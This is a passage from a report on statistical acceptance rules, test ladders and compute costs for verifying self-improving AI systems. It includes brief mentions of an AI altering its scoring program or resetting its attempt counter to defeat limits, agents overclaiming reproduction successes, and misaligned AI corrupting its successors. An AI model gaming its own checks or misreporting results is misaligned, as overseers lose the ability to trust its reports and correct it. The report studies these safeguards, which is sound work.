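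*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, a system developed at JPMorgan that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. One of its components, a gate, lowers a candidate change's certified gain in case the change itself alters the conditions of the test. The size of this correction depends on a sensitivity that the designer has to know, and Sengupta does not prove that the whole system is safe. The live coding experiments left out this gate because it took too long, so their improvements (for example, from 29 to 34 solved tasks out of 52) are not evidence that it works.

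Safe Harness addresses changes that fix some failures but break tasks the agent already handles. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, its current title, require a minimum gain λ from failed tasks and limit the average change on previously successful ones to δ (here a limit on change, not an error budget). If the agent fails a share Z of tasks, the overall gain is at least

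λ − (1 − Z) · δ

If an agent fails 40% of tasks and the limit on the average change is 0.05, failed tasks must contribute more than 0.03 to the overall score. An agent with a nearly perfect score may have too few failed tasks left to produce the required gain. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose a version that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the full loss allowed.

### How strict should the rule be?

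A strict rule may mainly exclude changes that would have done little harm. In a second set of simulations by Wu and colleagues, at least one bad change got through in 3.35% to 3.95% of trajectories when each candidate faced a 5% test, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shared budget. Nearly all the additional bad changes had no effect. When the largest available gains were small, the shared budget reduced the number of real improvements accepted by about three quarters, from 1.30 to 0.32 per trajectory.

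Small tests make these losses worse. With at most 512 observations, the chance of confirming a gain of 0.10 in that simulation fell from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the tenth attempt's level. Even the best possible test would have had at most a 14.6% chance at that level. Wu and colleagues also prove that if each attempt can use only a fixed maximum amount of evidence, a system with a finite lifetime budget will eventually stop adopting changes. Using larger tests in later attempts can prevent this.

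Cai and colleagues found a similar bottleneck when agents revised their own harnesses for data science problems. In a later check, about 95 of 288 candidates appeared to meet the targets, but the acceptance rule had adopted only two. Many of the 95 may not have been improvements overall, because the targets allowed large changes on tasks the agent could already solve. But the rule rejected one candidate because its original test had too few items, and further testing supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the check's tasks.

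Tolerating small losses lets more improvements through. Gao and colleagues varied TRUST's tolerance in one of their six settings:

| Tolerated loss (points) | Final gain (points) | Adopted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No changes adopted |
| 5 | 4.87 | 0% |
| 10 | 11.58 | 10% |
| 15 | 11.59 | 58% |

The best tolerance probably depends on the number of items and the size of the available gains, so 10 points is not a general recommendation. Small losses can also accumulate. Ten changes that each lower the score by five points would lower it by 50 in total, yet none would count as bad under a 10-point tolerance. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline in medical software in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Comparing each candidate with an older approved version, as well as with the incumbent, can reveal this decline.

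A lifetime budget makes most sense when one bad change could do lasting damage, such as a change to a training recipe that shapes every later model. For a prompt or tool that the system can easily restore, limiting the risk from each candidate or the share of accepted changes that are bad will usually block fewer good changes. In both cases, running larger tests is a safer way to find small improvements than loosening the threshold.

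### What no acceptance rule covers

A certificate applies only to the score that the test measures. A system can score better and still be worse, as when Bing's searches per user rose because its results had got worse. Adding scores for other abilities helps only with harms that someone thought to measure.

Conditions can also change after adoption. A candidate's certified gain of 0.01 disappears if 1% of its tasks are replaced by new ones on which it always fails and the old version always succeeds. Cai and colleagues show how to subtract an allowance for such shifts, but this requires knowing how large the shifts could be. Adopting other changes alters the conditions too. If two candidates each beat the same incumbent, neither result certifies that the two combined would beat it.

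Effects that appear only at scale, such as HybridNorm's breakdown at 3 billion weights, are a particular problem for changes to training. The guarantee applies to a large model only if the tests include models of that size, or if someone has separate evidence that the gain transfers.

Finally, a system could change the test itself. Wu and colleagues assume that it cannot alter the scoring program, the test data, the acceptance test or the record of error levels already used. Resetting the attempt counter alone would defeat the lifetime limit. If every attempt used the first error level of 2.5%, the chance of accepting at least one of 40 useless candidates could reach 64%, even with independent tests.

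A permanent ban on changing the test would prevent people from fixing its mistakes. Hugging Face's agent, for instance, found a grading program that rejected correct answers. Someone outside the system would have to approve any fix, and earlier certificates would not automatically apply to the corrected score.

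## How much would checking slow a system that improves itself?

Testing a batch of changes to a training recipe can take about as much compute as the final training run. Large AI companies already use several times that much compute on experiments, so the extra compute alone would probably slow them only a little. Checking would slow them much more if small tests are poor predictors of results at larger scale, or if some tests take months no matter how many chips and agents a company has.

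### What a ladder of tests costs

A compute-optimal model with a tenth of the weights takes about a hundredth of the compute to train, so a system can test many candidate changes on small models and only the best ones on larger models. Suppose it has 100 candidates for a model with 100 billion weights, and the final run will occupy the whole cluster for 90 days.

| Model size in the test | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Compute per run (share of final run) | Total compute | Days on the same cluster |
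|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 3 | 0.01% | 3% | 2.7 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 3 | 1% | 60% | 54 |
| 32 billion | 3 | 1 | 10% | 30% | 27 |
| All stages | | | | 93% | 84 |

The middle stage takes almost two-thirds of the compute. Using one seed instead of three in the first two stages would cut the total by 42 percentage points, to 51% of a final run's compute.

Fair comparisons take more compute. Running the incumbent at every size, with the same number of seeds, adds 13 percentage points and brings the total to 106%. Trying five settings for each of the 20 candidates in the middle stage would add as much compute as another final run, although shorter trials could reduce that. Even then, single runs in the last stage can reveal a breakdown or a large gain, but not a small gain.

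The ladder can still save more compute than it uses. If all three finalists are real gains of 1.1× and multiply fully, they combine to 1.33×, which cuts the compute needed for a model of the same quality by 25%. The savings would offset the 93% after about four final runs of the same size, or after a single run with four times the compute.

### When small tests predict badly

The slowdown depends mostly on how many candidates the smallest test can eliminate. If that test is very reliable, the system might send only five candidates to the middle stage and one to the last. If it is no better than chance, every candidate has to start on a larger model.

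| Quality of the small tests | Compute (final runs) |
|---|---|
| The 1-billion test is very reliable | 0.28 |
| The ladder above | 0.93 |
| The 1-billion test is useless, so all 100 start at 10 billion | 3.3 |
| The 10-billion test is useless too, so all 100 start at 32 billion | 10 |

A system with a fixed budget would lose improvements instead. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates are real improvements. A first stage that keeps 80% of the real improvements would pass eight of them to the middle stage, while one that picks 20 candidates at random would pass only two on average. Better small tests therefore make checking faster and let more real improvements through.

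### Companies already spend more on experiments than on final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research and development compute. The rest of that total goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never release.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Share of the remainder that one ladder per final run would take |
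|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 13% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 27% |

The last column applies the 93% ladder to their figures. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, so the ladder would take about a tenth of the spending on other R&D compute.

These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI based OpenAI's total on press reports of investor documents that included projections for late 2024, and guessed how many years one of the research costs covered. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu inferred the cost of final runs from the models' estimated compute. Spending also overstates how much computation the experiments use, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

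Lourie and colleagues also describe experiments as the dominant cost of developing a model, citing Denain and Wu and a study of training costs by Cottier and colleagues (2025). Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Would compute limit AI-driven research?

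If AI agents could do all the research, the supply of researchers could grow very quickly while the supply of chips stayed almost fixed. Economists describe the result with a formula for research output:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), γ sets the weight of compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits output, however much labor is added. With equal weights and a starting point of K = L = 1, that limit is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace.

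| ρ | Highest possible pace with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this trade-off at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when the inputs are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements.

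As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. That gives an estimate of σ = 2.58, which implies that labor could replace compute fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could pay for near the size of the largest models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

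The second result would make a software-only explosion unlikely, because AI progress could then accelerate without limit on fixed compute only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off the same acceleration.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times the compute of its final training runs. A constant error would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of large experiments, so the regression mostly measures how the number of employees changed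 with relative prices.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits AI progress less than estimates from other industries suggest. One estimate for American manufacturing implies that adding researchers without adding compute could speed up progress by at most about 6×. But manufacturing data cover only small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while AI research could involve a millionfold increase in researchers who also get smarter. Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10× is implausible for AI research and puts ρ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute, between −0.2 and 0.

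More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Whitfill and Wu reply that the largest models benefit equally, so the number of experiments near the largest size stays the same. Which view is right depends largely on whether the results of small experiments predict those of large ones.

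Forethought adds that for a decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments near the largest size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is useful evidence, but the number of researchers and the total compute for experiments also grew over that period, and either could have offset the effect of running fewer large experiments.

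Any past gains that depended on ever larger training runs would not continue if compute were fixed. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies re-measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues from universities, AI companies and policy groups call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute, which would fill the largest gap in Whitfill and Wu's data.

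### How much slower would progress be?

A simpler formula gives a rough answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 · compute^0.45

If OpenAI spent a tenth of its experimental compute on a ladder that yielded nothing useful, progress would slow by about 5% (0.9^0.45 ≈ 0.95). At MiniMax, where the ladder would take 27% of experimental compute, progress would slow by about 13%. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the slowdowns would be the full 10% and 27%. All of these figures overstate the loss, because laboratories also find their improvements through testing.

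In this model, ten times as much labor with the same compute makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, so compute becomes more valuable as labor becomes abundant. Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, AI's share falls to 44%. The exponents are assumptions, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which share is closer to the truth.

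Making ideas easier to produce could also increase the amount of checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code doesn't measure the number of candidate changes, but eight times as many candidates would raise the compute needed for the ladder from 0.93 to 7.4 final runs.

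### Fast progress despite many failures

Most candidate improvements fail, yet algorithms have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, which covered only pretraining, was about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, estimates a yearly reduction of 16× to 60× for matching a capability that other models have already reached.

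Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

This pace is possible even with a high failure rate, because a few successes are enough. If an average success is worth 1.1× and the gains multiply, a sixfold improvement in a year takes about 19 successes. If one candidate in 20 works, that means testing about 380. If each ladder delivered three successes, six or seven ladders would be enough, at a cost of about six final runs. That is less than OpenAI spent on other R&D compute in 2024. Real ladders would often deliver fewer than three successes, and gains usually overlap, so the true cost would be higher.

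The measured pace of progress already reflects the testing that companies do now. This is good evidence that fast progress is possible with testing, but not that progress would stay as fast under much stricter rules.

### When is it cheaper to undo a mistake?

Useless changes do little immediate harm, and a system that keeps its old versions can undo many harmful ones. It could therefore skip some expensive tests and repair mistakes later. Suppose a change has probability p of spoiling the final run, a spoiled run wastes a share L of the compute, and a test that would catch the problem costs c. The test saves compute on average if

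p · L > c

If a test uses a tenth of the final run's compute and a failure would waste the whole run, the test saves compute on average when the chance of failure is above 10%. If monitoring would catch the failure a fifth of the way through the run, the chance must be above 50%. In the 2026 audit of Transformer modifications, training broke down for 3 of 12 changes at 3 billion weights, so a risk above 10% is realistic for new architectures. Small adjustments to a proven recipe are probably much safer.

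Undoing a change also takes more work the longer it has been in place. If the system has since adopted ten other changes, it tested all of them against the faulty version. Re-testing those ten at 10 billion weights with three seeds each would take 30% of the compute of a final run, not counting new baseline runs. Restoring the old code would not recover the compute already spent or remove a faulty model's influence on the data used to train later models. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could deliberately corrupt their successors.

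### Can agents do the checking?

Agents could reduce the human work of checking, but their record so far is mixed. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers fixed the target, the tolerance and the compute budget in advance. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced each reported number back to the run that produced it.

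| What the papers' authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts (18%) as reproductions. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budgets on average, so lack of compute was rarely the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

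The agents also judged their own work poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 made 43 of their 128 claims of success, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, claimed too few successes, with 19 claims and 27 confirmed reproductions. A self-improving system therefore needs a separate check of the evidence, not just the report of the agent that ran the test. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor's verdicts, which suggests that a model can do part of this checking.

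At these success rates, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a claim. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of true claims and appears to reproduce 5% of false ones. A success multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 8, while a failure multiplies them by only 0.62. A claim with a 50% chance of being true would still have a 38% chance after a failed attempt. A system that rejected every candidate improvement its agents could not get working would discard many that work.

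These results probably understate what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the method faithfully but missed the target. Without human reproductions, nobody can tell whether the agent, the random seed or the paper caused the miss. Rebuilding an unfamiliar paper is also harder than testing a change in the system's own code. Recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents re-run code that is known to work.

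The cost was low, at $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction, but agents that check many candidates still need compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running agents, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. Cheaper agents ease only the first.

### Tests that take a fixed time

Some faults appear only in a full-size model, and others only after long use. For example, an agent's memory might work well for weeks before it fills up with errors. Testing several candidates in parallel doesn't shorten the time each test takes.

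Checking would cause the clearest delay when it requires a full-size training run. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects it to stop growing at around nine months because longer runs make poor economic sense. A laboratory can use the final run as the full-size test, without a separate run, but it then learns the result only after using the compute and can't tell which of several new changes caused a problem.

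Fixed delays matter more as everything else speeds up. If a share f of the development cycle cannot be shortened and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of today's cycle that cannot be shortened | Everything else 10× as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× |

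Chan and colleagues describe a scenario, which ignores limits on compute and data, in which AI systems take over all AI research and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. Ninety days at that speed would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace. A system that waited for a 90-day test to finish before each further improvement could not sustain the tenfold pace.

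Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could shorten the delay by repeatedly training the same model further instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training. It is unclear how much either approach can shorten it.

A system could also keep working with the candidate version while a long test runs, and return to the old version if the candidate fails. Suppose the test takes 30 days and 10% of candidates fail. Waiting for the result would delay the system by 30 days per candidate, while continuing would lose an average of three days of work. Long tests would therefore slow the system fairly little when it can undo the change. If a change could cause lasting damage before the test ends, the system would have to wait the full 30 days.
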